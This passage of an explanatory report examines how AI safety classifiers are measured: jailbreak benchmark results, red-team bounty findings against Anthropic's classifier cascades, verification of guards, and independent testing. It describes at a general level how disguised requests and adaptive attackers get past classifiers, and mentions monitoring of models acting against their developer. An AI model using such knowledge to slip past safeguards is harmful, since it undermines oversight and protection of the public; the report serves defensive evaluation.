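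*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested eight AI models, without separate classifiers, on plain and disguised requests. Disguising 264 requests raised the average share of unsafe answers from 11.1% to 18.7%. The share varied by category of attack, from 12.0% for the least effective to 35.7% for the most effective. For requests about violent crime, it rose from 1.6% to 16.7%, so the results on plain requests gave almost no indication of how the models would do under attack.

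These rates depend on an automated judge. On a sample that people had labelled, it passed 16.4% of unsafe answers and flagged 37.9% of safe ones. At those error rates, it would have flagged 37.9% of the benchmark's answers even if all were safe. The measured rates are much lower, so the judge must have flagged a smaller share of safe answers there. The large differences between attacks are probably real, but the exact rates are uncertain.

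Neither BELLS nor the MLCommons benchmark covers attacks spread over several turns of a conversation. *HE-Guardrail* (2026) cites evidence that even guards that process the whole session are vulnerable to attackers who adapt as they go.

### How many attacks did Anthropic's red-teamers find?

Benchmarks replay fixed attacks. Cunningham and colleagues also used a fixed set, about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers whose work wasn't used to train the classifiers. This is a quick way to compare designs, but the people who wrote those attacks weren't responding to the new classifier. To test against attackers who were, Anthropic paid red-teamers to attack four of its systems directly, with maximum rewards of $25,000 to $35,000.

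Red-teamers received eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and looked for a single method that would get detailed answers to all of them. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it worked on at least six questions, meaning that each answer scored at least half as well as an unguarded model's on a list of key details.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | Rate per thousand queries | 95% interval |
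|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 | 0.010 to 0.032 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.001 to 0.032 |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.003 to 0.021 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.0001 to 0.028 |

The last column gives exact Poisson intervals, which treat the vulnerabilities as rare, independent events. The newest system is in the last row. If its true rate were at the upper limit, red-teamers would find one vulnerability or none only 2.5% of the time. That limit is an average of 5.57 vulnerabilities per 198,000 queries, or 0.028 per thousand. If the true rate were at the lower limit, they would find at least one only 2.5% of the time.

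The measured rate fell by almost three-quarters from the oldest system to the newest, but all four intervals overlap. Two systems can differ even if their intervals overlap, so it is better to compare the oldest and newest directly. Together they received 893,000 queries, 22% of which went to the newest. If both had the same underlying rate, each of the 14 vulnerabilities would have a 22% chance of being in the newest system. The chance that it had one or none would be about 15%, so luck could easily explain the drop. The newest system's rate could be anything from less than 1% of the oldest system's to 1.8 times as high.

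None of the other pairs differs clearly either. The three later systems together had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, a rate less than half the oldest system's. If the true rates were equal, a difference at least this large in their favour would occur about 4.5% of the time. This is weak evidence that the later designs are better, partly because the grouping was chosen after the results were known. Anthropic would need about six million queries to expect 30 vulnerabilities at the newest system's measured rate.

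For the last two systems, Anthropic also replaced four of the eight questions, gave participants the old questions with their scoring guides, and shifted the rewards towards attacks that worked on every question. The systems protected different Claude models too. Some of these changes probably made attacks easier to find and others may have discouraged partial successes, so their combined effect is hard to guess.

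Who takes part may matter even more. No participant in the reward programme found an attack that got the third system to answer all eight questions. But expert red-teamers outside the programme found such attacks, with substantial effort and automated tools.

### What does a rate per query mean when attackers learn?

A false alarm rate of 0.05% means the classifier will flag about 50 of the next 100,000 harmless conversations. A vulnerability rate doesn't predict an attacker's next query in the same way. Someone might fail 20,000 times while developing a method and then succeed nearly every time. The vulnerability rate would be about 0.05 per thousand queries during the search and close to 1,000 per thousand afterwards.

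The rate also depends on how red-teamers search. If one finds a vulnerability with 1,000 careful queries and another finds it by sending 100,000 small variations with a program, their rates differ by a factor of 100 against the same classifier. Because the queries build on one another, the Poisson intervals are probably too narrow. If two or three skilled people found most of the vulnerabilities, a different group could easily have found many more or many fewer.

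Anthropic counted only queries from users who had more than 5% of their queries refused, to exclude people who used the programme for other purposes. This is reasonable, but it could introduce another distortion because it would also exclude the queries of a very skilled attacker who rarely triggered the classifier.

Working time more closely measures how much effort an attack takes, which is what an operator wants to know. On the oldest system, the four attacks that worked on all eight questions took an average of 27 hours, by the red-teamers' estimates. The only such attack on the exchange classifier took 100 hours. On the newest system, the single high-risk vulnerability took 30 hours, and the whole group spent an estimated 1,736 hours.

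Cunningham and colleagues point out that the newest system's minimum discovery time, 30 hours, is the longest of the four systems. But that system had just one discovery, and a minimum tends to fall as the number of discoveries rises. If discovery times followed an exponential distribution with an average of 30 hours, the fastest of 13 would average about 2.3 hours. The newest system's minimum would therefore probably be higher even if each attack were equally hard to find.

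Averaging the time to success over only the successful attackers is misleading because it leaves out everyone who gave up. Suppose 50 people attack a classifier. Two succeed after 30 hours each, and the other 48 stop after 40 hours each. The average time to success is 30 hours, but the group spent 1,980 hours in total, or 990 per success. Medical researchers have the same problem when patients leave a trial early, and they solve it with survival curves. A red-team report could use the same method to estimate the share of attackers who succeed within 10, 30 and 100 hours, while accounting for those who stopped.

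Readers also need to know how skilled the attackers were, what tools and rewards they had, and whether they could see the classifier's scores or only its refusals. The test should cover the whole service, because Anthropic found that bugs in the surrounding software can let attacks through even when the classifier works.

### Can a mathematical proof replace red-teaming?

Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Red-Teaming* that red-teaming can show only that the attacks people tried have failed. They instead attempted to prove a property of a whole region of possible inputs.

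Many guards turn a text into a list of numbers, multiply each number by a weight, add the results and a constant, and convert the total to a score between 0 and 1. Kezins and colleagues collected these lists for known harmful texts and drew a box around them by taking the lowest and highest value of each number. The lowest possible total in the box is:

lowest total = the sum over all numbers of the smaller of (weight × lowest value) and (weight × highest value), plus the constant

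If the score for the lowest total in the box is above the threshold, the guard will flag every point in the box. For example, a guard might take two numbers, with weights of 2 and −1, a constant of 0 and a threshold of 0.5. If the first number ranges from 1 to 3 and the second from 0 to 1, the lowest total is 2 − 1 = 1. Its score is 0.73, so the guard flags every point. If the second number can reach 3, the lowest total is −1 and its score is 0.27, so the guard misses at least one point.

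Kezins and colleagues trained three guards, based on the language models BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B, to detect toxic text. Every box failed for every guard, even when they divided the harmful texts into clusters and drew a smaller box around each. They describe this as proof of safety holes. But some of the harmful texts used to draw the boxes scored only 0.002 to 0.070, far below the thresholds. A box that contains a text the guard misses can't pass, and scoring the texts would have been enough to reveal those misses. The lowest-scoring corner of a box also may not correspond to any real text.

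They also tried a weaker, probabilistic version, in which they fitted bell curves to the numbers for the harmful texts and calculated how much of each curve lay above the threshold.

| Guard | Share above the threshold, from the fitted curves | Harmful test texts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 90% | 85 of 100 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80% | 100 of 100 |
| BERT | 55% | 86 of 100 |

The large disagreement for BERT suggests that the curves fit its scores poorly, so these shares are estimates and not guarantees. Lowering BERT's threshold raised its share to 100%, but the guard then flagged 59 of 100 harmless test texts.

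Even a box that passed would offer limited protection against an attacker, because the proof covers only the guard's final calculation and only texts whose numbers fall inside the box. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single box contained only 23% of harmful texts that hadn't been used to draw it. An attacker would look for a harmful text outside the box. The proof takes very little compute, so a developer could repeat it whenever a guard is retrained, but red-teamers would still have to search for attacks it doesn't cover.

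## How should several classifiers working in sequence be scored?

A bank that worries about cloned voices can put a countermeasure in front of its speaker verifier. A caller gets in only if the countermeasure accepts the speech as genuine and the verifier accepts the speaker. Each detector has its own error rates, but customers and fraudsters care about the pair's combined decision. AI companies also run safety classifiers in sequence, and classifiers that do well individually may not do well together.

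### The better countermeasure can make a worse door

*t-EER* (Kinnunen, Lee and colleagues, 2023) combined four countermeasures from the 2021 ASVspoof challenge with the same verifier. One countermeasure had a lower equal error rate than another by itself (8.66% against 9.26%), but a higher combined error rate with the verifier attached (10.34% against 9.37%).

Suppose, for example, that the verifier rejects 2% of genuine customers, and accepts 2% of ordinary impostors and 40% of spoofs. The bank can add countermeasure A or B, and the errors of either one are independent of the verifier's.

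| | With A | With B |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine speech rejected by the countermeasure | 1% | 5% |
| Spoofs accepted by the countermeasure | 10% | 2% |
| Average of those two rates | 5.5% | 3.5% |
| Genuine customers rejected by the pair | 3.0% | 6.9% |
| Ordinary impostors accepted by the pair | 2.0% | 1.9% |
| Spoofs accepted by the pair | 4.0% | 0.8% |

B has the lower average error by itself. But the verifier already stops 60% of spoofs, so some of B's strictness is wasted, and the verifier can't readmit customers B has rejected. Which pair is better depends on how common spoofs are and how much damage each kind of error does.

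### Three ways to score the pair

The tandem detection cost function (t-DCF) extends NIST's detection cost to three kinds of trial: targets (genuine customers), ordinary impostors and spoofs. Kinnunen, Delgado and colleagues (2020), in *Tandem Assessment of Spoofing Countermeasures and Automatic Speaker Verification*, define it as:

t-DCF = Cmiss × p(target) × R + Cfa × p(impostor) × I + Cspoof × p(spoof) × S

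The three priors add up to 1, and each kind of error has its own cost. R, I and S are the error rates of the pair:

- R, targets rejected = Mc + (1 − Mc) × Mv
- I, impostors accepted = (1 − Mc) × Fv
- S, spoofs accepted = Sc × Sv

The countermeasure rejects a share Mc of genuine speech and accepts a share Sc of spoofs. The verifier rejects a share Mv of targets and accepts a share Fv of impostors and a share Sv of spoofs.

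In their banking example, Kinnunen and colleagues weight accepting any fraudster ten times as heavily as rejecting a customer. They choose what share of trials are spoofs and split the rest into 99% targets and 1% impostors. If 5% of trials are spoofs, the t-DCF in the invented example is 0.050 with A and 0.071 with B. If 20% are spoofs, it is 0.105 with A and 0.072 with B, so the ranking reverses.

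The reason is easier to see with the verifier's numbers filled in. At 5% spoofs, the formula becomes:

t-DCF = 0.021 + 0.92 × Mc + 0.20 × Sc

The 0.021 comes from the verifier and would remain even with a perfect countermeasure. An extra percentage point of rejected genuine speech adds more than four times as much to the score as an extra point of accepted spoofs. At 20% spoofs, the two errors have nearly equal weights. If the bank expects no spoofs, it should normally have no countermeasure, because the countermeasure would only turn customers away.

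The t-DCF needs separate scores from the two detectors, and some newer systems produce only one. Shim, Jung and colleagues, in *a-DCF*, therefore proposed an architecture-agnostic version. It has the same three terms, but the tester measures R, I and S directly from the system's final decisions:

a-DCF(t) = Cmiss × p(target) × R(t) + Cfa × p(impostor) × I(t) + Cspoof × p(spoof) × S(t)

Here t is the single threshold on the final score. A chain can also produce a final score by giving a trial minus infinity if the first detector rejects it, and the second detector's score otherwise.

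The third measure, the tandem equal error rate, uses no costs or priors. The tester moves both thresholds until all three error rates of the pair are the same:

tandem EER = R = I = S

An ordinary equal error rate (EER) computed over impostors and spoofs together depends on the mix of the two. For the 2021 challenge's verifier, it was 7.6% with impostors only, 25.2% with an even mix and 38.5% with spoofs only. The tandem EER was the same for every mix. But it treats all three errors as equally important, which few banks would accept.

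| Measure | Scores needed | Priors and costs | Assumes the stages err independently |
|---|---|---|---|
| t-DCF | One from each stage | Chosen for the application | Yes |
| a-DCF | One for the whole system | Chosen for the application | No |
| Tandem EER | One from each stage | None | Yes |

Setting two thresholds in advance is harder than setting one. In the synthetic-speech part of the 2019 challenge, the best entry had a normalised t-DCF of 0.037 when Kinnunen and colleagues chose the countermeasure's threshold on the test data, and 0.326 when they chose it on the development data. They also had no formula for the best pair of thresholds, so the Bayes threshold for a single detector can't be applied directly to two detectors in sequence.

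### Rankings that change with the measure

Among ASVspoof 5 teams that used no outside data, T47, T24 and T45 came second, third and fourth in the countermeasure track. In the track for complete systems, T45 came first, ahead of T47 and T24. The two rankings aren't perfectly comparable, because T45 combined four countermeasures in the countermeasure track and twelve in the complete-system track, which also left out some kinds of compression.

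The leader also depended on which metric the organisers used to score complete systems. T45 had the lowest a-DCF, 0.28. Wang and colleagues report that T47 had the lowest t-DCF, 0.53, and the lowest tandem EER, 7.49%, but these rankings included only teams that had submitted separate scores for the two stages. The challenge's t-DCF also replaced each team's verifier with the organisers' own, so it measured how well a team's countermeasure protected that verifier, while the a-DCF measured the team's own complete system.

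The assumed share of spoofs can change which system scores better, even on a single measure. Shim and colleagues tested two systems on data from the 2019 challenge, one better at rejecting spoofs and the other better at rejecting impostors. When spoofs were assumed to be 5% of trials, the first system had the lower (better) a-DCF, at 0.022 against 0.027. When they were assumed to be 1%, the second system did, at 0.042 against 0.058.

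The order of the stages can also matter when only one threshold is fixed. If both are fixed, two detectors that must both accept give the same decisions in either order. Shim and colleagues fixed the first stage's threshold and varied the second's. When a verifier with a very loose threshold came first, the a-DCF was 0.155, because the countermeasure that made the final decision couldn't tell one speaker from another. With a stricter threshold on the same verifier, the a-DCF was 0.022. The tandem EER was 1.23% in both cases because it is calculated by varying both thresholds, so it can't show that the first threshold was set badly.

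### Anthropic's cascade

In the two-stage system that Cunningham and colleagues described in January 2026, the probe that screens every exchange multiplies the model's internal activations by learned weights and adds them up. It then averages the results over recent tokens so that one odd word doesn't trigger a flag. About 5.5% of traffic goes on to the larger classifier, a fine-tuned version of Claude Haiku 4.5. For these exchanges, the final score is a weighted sum of the two scores in log-odds:

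final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

If the probe scores an exchange at 4 and the classifier scores it at −3, the final score is 0.85. With a threshold of 0, the system would refuse to answer even though the classifier alone would have let the exchange through.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on every layer of the open model Gemma 3 27B needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations, roughly 21,000 times as many.

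| System | Compute, relative to the oldest system |
|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 |

An earlier Anthropic study, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues' *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, gives a simple formula for the cost of a cascade:

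total cost = cost of stage 1 + share passed on × cost of stage 2

In the third system, the first classifier used about a third as much compute as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. If running the second classifier on all traffic takes 1 unit of compute, the cascade takes 0.33 + 0.10, or 0.43. Replacing the first classifier with a probe that needs almost no compute and passes on 5.5% reduces this to about 0.055, which accounts for the eightfold reduction between the last two rows. The fortyfold reduction from the single exchange classifier is also partly due to the newer second-stage classifier, which needed only a third as much compute when run by itself, partly because of engineering improvements unrelated to the cascade.

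### When can you multiply the stages' error rates?

Suppose the first stage catches 99% of harmful exchanges and passes them on, and the second catches 95% of those it receives. If both must flag an exchange before the system refuses, the chain catches 0.99 × 0.95, or about 94%. (A weighted sum like Anthropic's complicates this slightly, because a confident probe can outvote the classifier.)

This calculation is exact only because the 95% refers to exchanges that passed the first stage. A tester who measured the second stage on all harmful exchanges would have to assume that the two stages' errors are independent. In this example the assumption hardly matters for misses, because the chain catches between 94% (if the stages' misses never overlap) and 95% (if the second stage misses everything the first misses).

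Whether the stages' errors are independent matters much more for errors that require both stages to be wrong. Suppose the first stage wrongly flags 5% of harmless exchanges and the second, by itself, wrongly flags 0.1%. If these errors are independent, the chain wrongly flags 0.005% of harmless exchanges, but if the first stage flags every harmless exchange that the second would flag, the chain's rate is 0.1%, twenty times as high.

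Anthropic's figures suggest this overlap can be large. Its single exchange classifier refused 0.038% of production traffic. The cascade of two classifiers refused 0.036%, although its first stage passed only about a tenth of the traffic to the second. If the two stages' errors had been independent, the rate would have been nearer 0.004%. The comparison is rough, because the cascade used a newer second-stage classifier and some refusals were correct. Still, a small classifier probably flags many of the exchanges that a large one flags.

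In the voice door, and in a safety system where either classifier can block an exchange, the dangerous error occurs only if both stages fail.

| Rule | Harm gets through if | A harmless user is blocked if |
|---|---|---|
| Either stage can block | Both stages miss it | Either stage is wrong |
| Both stages must flag | Either stage misses it | Both stages are wrong |

If two classifiers miss 1% and 5% of harmful content and either can block it, 0.05% gets through when their errors are independent, and up to 1% when they aren't.

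Kinnunen and colleagues defend the independence assumption in the t-DCF by arguing that a countermeasure and a verifier do different jobs, often with different training data and from different teams. They also admit that the assumption is practical, because it lets two parties measure their error rates separately. But even if the errors are independent within each type of attack, they may not be when the tester pools the types. Suppose half of all spoofs are good clones, of which the countermeasure accepts 20% and the verifier 80%. The other half are crude, and the countermeasure accepts none of them while the verifier accepts 20%. Over all spoofs, the countermeasure accepts 10% and the verifier 50%. Multiplying these rates predicts that 5% of spoofs will pass both systems, but 8% do. Pooling jailbreak families of different quality would have the same effect on safety classifiers.

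### How correlated are probes and classifiers?

Cunningham and colleagues found a lower rank correlation between the scores of the probe and the Haiku-based classifier than between those of the Haiku-based classifier and a smaller one on their fixed set of jailbreak exchanges. Averaging the probe's scores with the Haiku-based classifier's also stopped more attacks than averaging the two classifiers' scores. They chose the weights for each pair on the test attacks, which favours every combination, but equal weights worked almost as well for the probe and the Haiku-based classifier.

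This is good evidence that a probe adds more than a second classifier does, but weaker evidence that the probe's misses are independent of the classifier's. A rank correlation covers all the exchanges, while a chain's miss rate depends on the few that the detectors score lowest. The probe also learned from another Anthropic classifier's labels, so the two could miss some of the same exchanges. A tester can settle this by counting how many harmful exchanges both detectors miss at the thresholds in use.

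In the earlier Anthropic study, a cascade sometimes did slightly better than its strongest classifier alone, even without averaging the scores. Cunningham and colleagues think the weak first stage removed many of the strong one's false alarms but few of its correct detections. They warn that this may not hold against attackers who adapt. If someone finds a disguise that gets past the first stage 80% of the time, the cascade can catch at most 20% of those attacks, however good the second stage is.

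The safest way to score a cascade is therefore to run every test conversation through the whole chain and count the final decisions, as the a-DCF does. In live traffic, the operator can also send the second stage a random sample of the exchanges that the first stage passed as harmless. At Anthropic's escalation rate, a 1% sample would raise the second stage's workload only from 5.5% to about 6.4% of traffic. Because harm is rare, the sample would contain few harmful exchanges, and the operator would still need red-team attacks to measure misses.

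### The model's refusals and human review

The model is also a stage in the sequence, because it refuses many harmful requests itself. When Cunningham and colleagues compared detectors on the jailbreak exchanges, they filtered out refusals, so an attack counted as successful only if the model gave a harmful answer and the classifier never flagged it. This is sensible, since a classifier shouldn't get credit for stopping an answer the model wouldn't have given.

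Suppose a tester sends 1,000 harmful requests, and the model refuses 800. The classifier flags all of those 800 and 150 of the other 200. Its detection rate is 95%, but it catches only 75% of the requests that the model would have answered. Multiplying the model's failure rate of 20% by the classifier's miss rate of 5% gives a success rate of 1% for harmful requests, but the actual rate is 5%, because all 50 requests the classifier missed were ones the model would answer. A report should give the classifier's detection rate among requests the model would answer, and the share of all harmful requests that succeed. For harmless requests, it should count a refusal by the model as a false alarm of the whole system, because the user gets no answer whether the model refuses or the classifier blocks the request.

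How to count human review depends on whether it comes before or after the system acts. If the system blocks first and a reviewer can later lift the block, review doesn't change how much harm gets through, but it shortens the blocks caused by false alarms. If the system waits for a reviewer to confirm the flag, review is another stage that can miss harm. If reviewers confirm 90% of correct flags, a chain that flags 94% of harmful cases acts on about 85% of them. The user may also receive the answer before the reviewer confirms the flag, so the operator should report the delay and count these cases separately from answers it blocked in time.

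### A three-class cost for safety classifiers

The voice measures suggest a similar cost for safety systems, with harmless, plainly harmful and disguised harmful requests in place of targets, impostors and spoofs. This is an extrapolation, not an established method:

cost = Cfa × p(harmless) × F + Cplain × p(plain) × Mplain + Cdisguised × p(disguised) × Mdisguised

F is the share of harmless requests that the whole system blocks, and the two M terms are the shares of plain and disguised harmful requests that succeed. These two kinds of miss and one kind of false alarm correspond to the errors of the voice-controlled door, which can let the wrong person in in two ways and reject the right one in one way.

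Take two invented systems and a million requests, 100 of them harmful. Each miss costs as much as 1,000 false alarms.

| | System X | System Y |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests blocked | 0.05% | 0.10% |
| Plain harmful requests that succeed | 1% | 5% |
| Disguised harmful requests that succeed | 60% | 20% |
| Total cost if 5 of the 100 are disguised | 4,450 | 6,750 |
| Total cost if 20 of the 100 are disguised | 13,300 | 9,000 |

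X is better if disguises are rare, and Y if they are common. A single pooled miss rate would hide this. Publishing the three rates separately lets readers apply their own priors and costs.

Because attackers can change the share of disguised requests, an operator should calculate the cost at several values of that share. The operator may also want a fourth class for harmless requests that look disguised. The general formula behind the a-DCF allows any number of classes, but each new class needs a prior, a cost and enough test cases to measure its error rate.

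## Who should run the tests and hold the answers?

In NIST's speaker evaluations, the teams that build the systems don't see the answers until they have submitted their scores. Many published figures for safety classifiers come from the company that built the classifier, chose the test conversations and decided which were harmful. Even if that company is honest, the error rates it publishes can be too low.

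### How a NIST evaluation runs

NIST ran its 2012 evaluation in five steps:

1. It published a plan that set the task, the rules and the weight of each kind of error.
2. Teams registered and received a list of 1,918 target speakers, with recordings of them from earlier evaluations.
3. When the evaluation began, NIST sent out the test recordings, along with some target speakers who were not on the list.
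4. Each team ran its own system on its own computers and sent NIST a score for every trial.
5. NIST applied the threshold that followed from the published weights, compared the decisions with its answers and calculated the errors.

| Rule | What could happen without it |
|---|---|
| NIST fixes the error weights in advance | Each team reports the setting at which it does best |
| The test recordings are new | Teams tune their systems on the test |
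| NIST keeps the answers | Teams try many versions and report the luckiest |
| Every team takes the same core test | Teams enter only the conditions that suit them |
| NIST calculates the errors | Teams count errors in different ways |

Luck can make a classifier look better than it is, even if nobody means to cheat. Suppose a developer tries 20 versions of a safety classifier on the same 60,000 harmless conversations, and each version has a true false alarm rate of 0.05%. The versions will average 30 false alarms, but if their errors are independent, the best one will have only about 20. If the developer picks that version and reports its result, the published rate will be about 0.033%, a third lower than the true rate.

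NIST did not examine the systems in 2012, so its procedure doesn't show which system produced the scores. An organiser testing safety classifiers could check that a company had entered the classifier it actually uses by sending some test conversations through the company's ordinary service and comparing the decisions with the submitted scores. If 300 decisions all match, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that no more than about 1% of decisions differ.

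### Closed and open conditions

Hiding the answers doesn't help much if a system has already learned from the test recordings. Before its fifth edition, ASVspoof let teams train only on data the organisers specified. But researchers had started building detectors on foundation models, which are large networks already trained on huge amounts of genuine speech. Although these detectors work better, their foundation models may have learned from the same recordings that the organisers used to make the spoofs. Wang and colleagues add that comparing systems built on different foundation models is unfair.

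ASVspoof 5 therefore had two conditions. In the closed condition, teams could train countermeasures only on the challenge's own training set. In the open condition, they could also use outside data and pretrained models, as long as these shared no speakers or recordings with the final test. For example, teams could use a model trained on the LibriSpeech collection but not one trained on LibriLight, because LibriLight includes speakers from the test.

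The same team won the complete-system track in both conditions, with an a-DCF of 0.28 in the closed condition and 0.07 in the open one. The closed condition shows which methods learn most from limited data, while the open condition is closer to what a company would use. Wang and colleagues expect real attackers and defenders to often train on the same public data, and say organisers find such overlap increasingly hard to avoid. Organisers can enforce the open condition only if they know what each foundation model was trained on.

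That is a bigger obstacle for safety classifiers, because developers usually build them on language models trained on much of the public web, where many benchmarks are available. Hu separates the results for WildGuard and Aegis on the benchmarks that overlap with their training data. On benchmarks without known overlap, the dedicated guards still had a lower average calibration error than the general-purpose models (0.13 against 0.205), though Hu could mark only the overlap that developers had documented.

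Safety-Flag could become contaminated too. Hu published the identity and correct label of every item so that others could reproduce the results and test new models. Future developers could train on those items, deliberately or by accident. A benchmark can avoid this by publishing a practice set with answers and writing new conversations for the final test after developers have finished their classifiers.

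### What developers can and can't check themselves

One great advantage developers have as testers is access to real traffic, which few outside testers could get. In June 2026, OpenAI used about 1.3 million conversations to predict how a model would behave after release. Its predictions were typically off by a factor of 1.5, according to *The Perilous State of Frontier AI* (2026).

But a developer can also overlook its own mistakes. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic disclosed an "eleven-month classifier gap" in its protection against chemical and biological misuse. Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing the gap, but its own checks had failed to reveal it for most of a year.

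### What outside bodies have tested

Independent groups can already test safety classifiers that anyone can buy or download, as CeSIA does with BELLS-O. Classifiers inside a service such as Claude are harder to test because ordinary users see their decisions but not their scores.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed the part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) on the danger that the company's own models act against its intentions. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, based on examples the company had left out of the public version.

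This monitoring covers AI models working inside Anthropic, so the review doesn't give error rates for the classifiers that screen users' requests. But it shows that a careful reader of the public version could have been too optimistic. The reviewers relied solely on Anthropic's internal report and ran no tests of their own. Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but redacted nothing.

AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, attacks safeguards directly. It works voluntarily with Anthropic and OpenAI, and says its tests of their biosecurity safeguards revealed dozens of vulnerabilities. Computer Weekly reports that AISI's red-teamers once needed minutes to find a universal jailbreak, one method that works on many harmful requests, but needed several hours after several generations of models. In May 2026, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported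 that they had needed about six hours to get hacking tips from the newest version of ChatGPT.

The rise from minutes to hours is good evidence that safeguards have improved against these attackers. But in February 2026 AISI published an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so hours of human work may become a less reliable measure. These tests also don't show how often the safeguards interrupt harmless users, so a company could do better on them just by blocking more requests.

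### Private conversations

A company can't simply hand its users' conversations to an outside tester. NIST's procedure partly solves this, because the organiser supplies the test and the company returns only scores. The procedure would also suit probes, which have to run alongside the guarded model on the company's computers. But the company sees the test conversations when it scores them, so the organiser needs new ones for every round. It is also hard to write tens of thousands of harmless conversations that resemble what users send.

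If the company scores its own traffic and supplies its own labels, the conversations stay private, but the company again holds the answers. An evaluator working inside the company could avoid this by drawing conversations at random and labelling the flagged ones there, so that only the counts leave the company. Measuring how many harmful conversations the classifier misses would still take a separate test.

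Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team of outside evaluators from METR would get access similar to an employee's. The team has six people, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), and Anthropic can still require it to redact certain sensitive findings.

Critics doubt that such evaluators are independent enough. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, published a month before the announcement, Gyges (2026) argued that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives METR. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that the research centre it works from also hosts some AI company employees. Gyges points out that conflict-of-interest rules would probably disqualify an accountant in a similar position.

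Control over publication may matter even more than social ties. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

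Error rates should be easier to publish. Anthropic said it made those redactions to protect information that could speed up other AI developers, and a false alarm rate would hardly do that. Before the test, a company and its evaluator could agree which figures to publish, whatever the result, much as NIST sets its measures in advance.

### Attacks that help attackers

A detailed account of how someone beat a classifier also helps the next attacker. The Star's article describes an AI system that gave AISI's red-teamers a recipe for a lethal mixture, but withholds the system's name for safety reasons. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* reports that AISI had tested 22 models, all anonymised, and found every one vulnerable to jailbreaks, but had published only two detailed evaluations.

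Publishing results anonymously makes it harder for attackers to pick a target, but it also prevents customers from telling which system is safer. ASVspoof publishes its results under team codes too, but this does less harm in a research contest, where few readers are choosing a product.

A tester can instead name the company and publish the miss rate for each family of attack, but keep the prompts secret. Secrecy also keeps the test useful, because developers can't train on prompts they haven't seen. Software security researchers often tell a company about a weakness privately and give it time to fix it before they publish. AISI has explored how far this practice could work for AI safeguards. It works less well if an attack also beats other companies' systems, since all of them would need time to respond.

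Publishing error rates can help an attacker choose a target, even if the test prompts are withheld. Hu acknowledges that Safety-Flag could reveal which guard misses a particular harm, but notes that the models and benchmarks are already public. That isn't true of a company's private classifier, so a tester may have good reason to delay publishing a very high miss rate for one type of attack.

### Companies with different policies

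A test shared across companies would penalise a company for allowing requests that its own policy permits. One solution is to test only requests that every company bans, such as those for help making biological weapons.

Hu's check of Safety-Flag's labels suggests that different judges can apply one policy consistently. Two AI models, one from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, relabelled 150 items without seeing the original labels. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.92, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. On the 25 items from the Aegis benchmark, they agreed much more with each other (0.91) than with the original labels (0.68 and 0.61). The sample is small, and the models may make the same mistakes. Both were given the policy, so the result doesn't show that OpenAI and Anthropic would agree on one.

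A shared core would work better for measuring misses than for measuring false alarms. In the earlier invented example with four grades of conversation, the classifier flagged 30 conversations that weren't clearly harmful, and only 6 of those were clearly benign. A test limited to clear cases would leave out the other 24, which are the most likely to involve scientists with legitimate questions. Companies could report results for those cases separately, each under its own published policy.

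Government bodies already cooperate on related tests. AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which is part of NIST, jointly evaluated the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Neither project measured a safety classifier's error rates, but they show that an outside body can examine rival developers in one exercise.

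### Do common benchmarks narrow research?

When many teams compete on one test, they may all end up building similar systems, as Wang and colleagues observe in ASVspoof 5. All five leading countermeasures in the open condition used one of two families of pretrained speech model, wav2vec 2.0 or WavLM. Three of the top five in the closed condition included AASIST, a network the organisers had provided as a baseline. In the complete-system track, the top three entries in each condition all used a type of network called ResNet to verify the speaker.

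The contest may not be the main reason the systems were so similar. Pretrained models are easy to reuse and work well, so researchers might have converged on them anyway. The teams still differed in how they altered training data and combined models. But the similarity is a concern because the four leading systems that the organisers retested did badly on most older and outside recordings. If several AI companies used safety classifiers with the same base model and training data, one way of disguising a harmful request might get past all of them.

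Relying on one source of data can also narrow research. Critics have repeatedly objected that ASVspoof takes its genuine speech from a single collection. In the fifth edition, that speech comes from people reading audiobooks in English. Wang and colleagues see some value in uniform training data because it makes a detector more likely to learn the traces of faking than incidental differences between microphones or rooms, but they recommend more varied recordings for the final test. A safety benchmark could similarly match the style and subject of its harmful and harmless training examples, then test on conversations from many sources.

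Ranking systems by error rates alone also encourages teams to combine models regardless of how much computation they use. The five leading countermeasures in the open condition each combined between two and six models. A safety classifier that screens every request has to use much less computation, so a benchmark that doesn't report computation could favour systems that no company would run on all its traffic.

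## How do error rates turn into incidents across millions of conversations?

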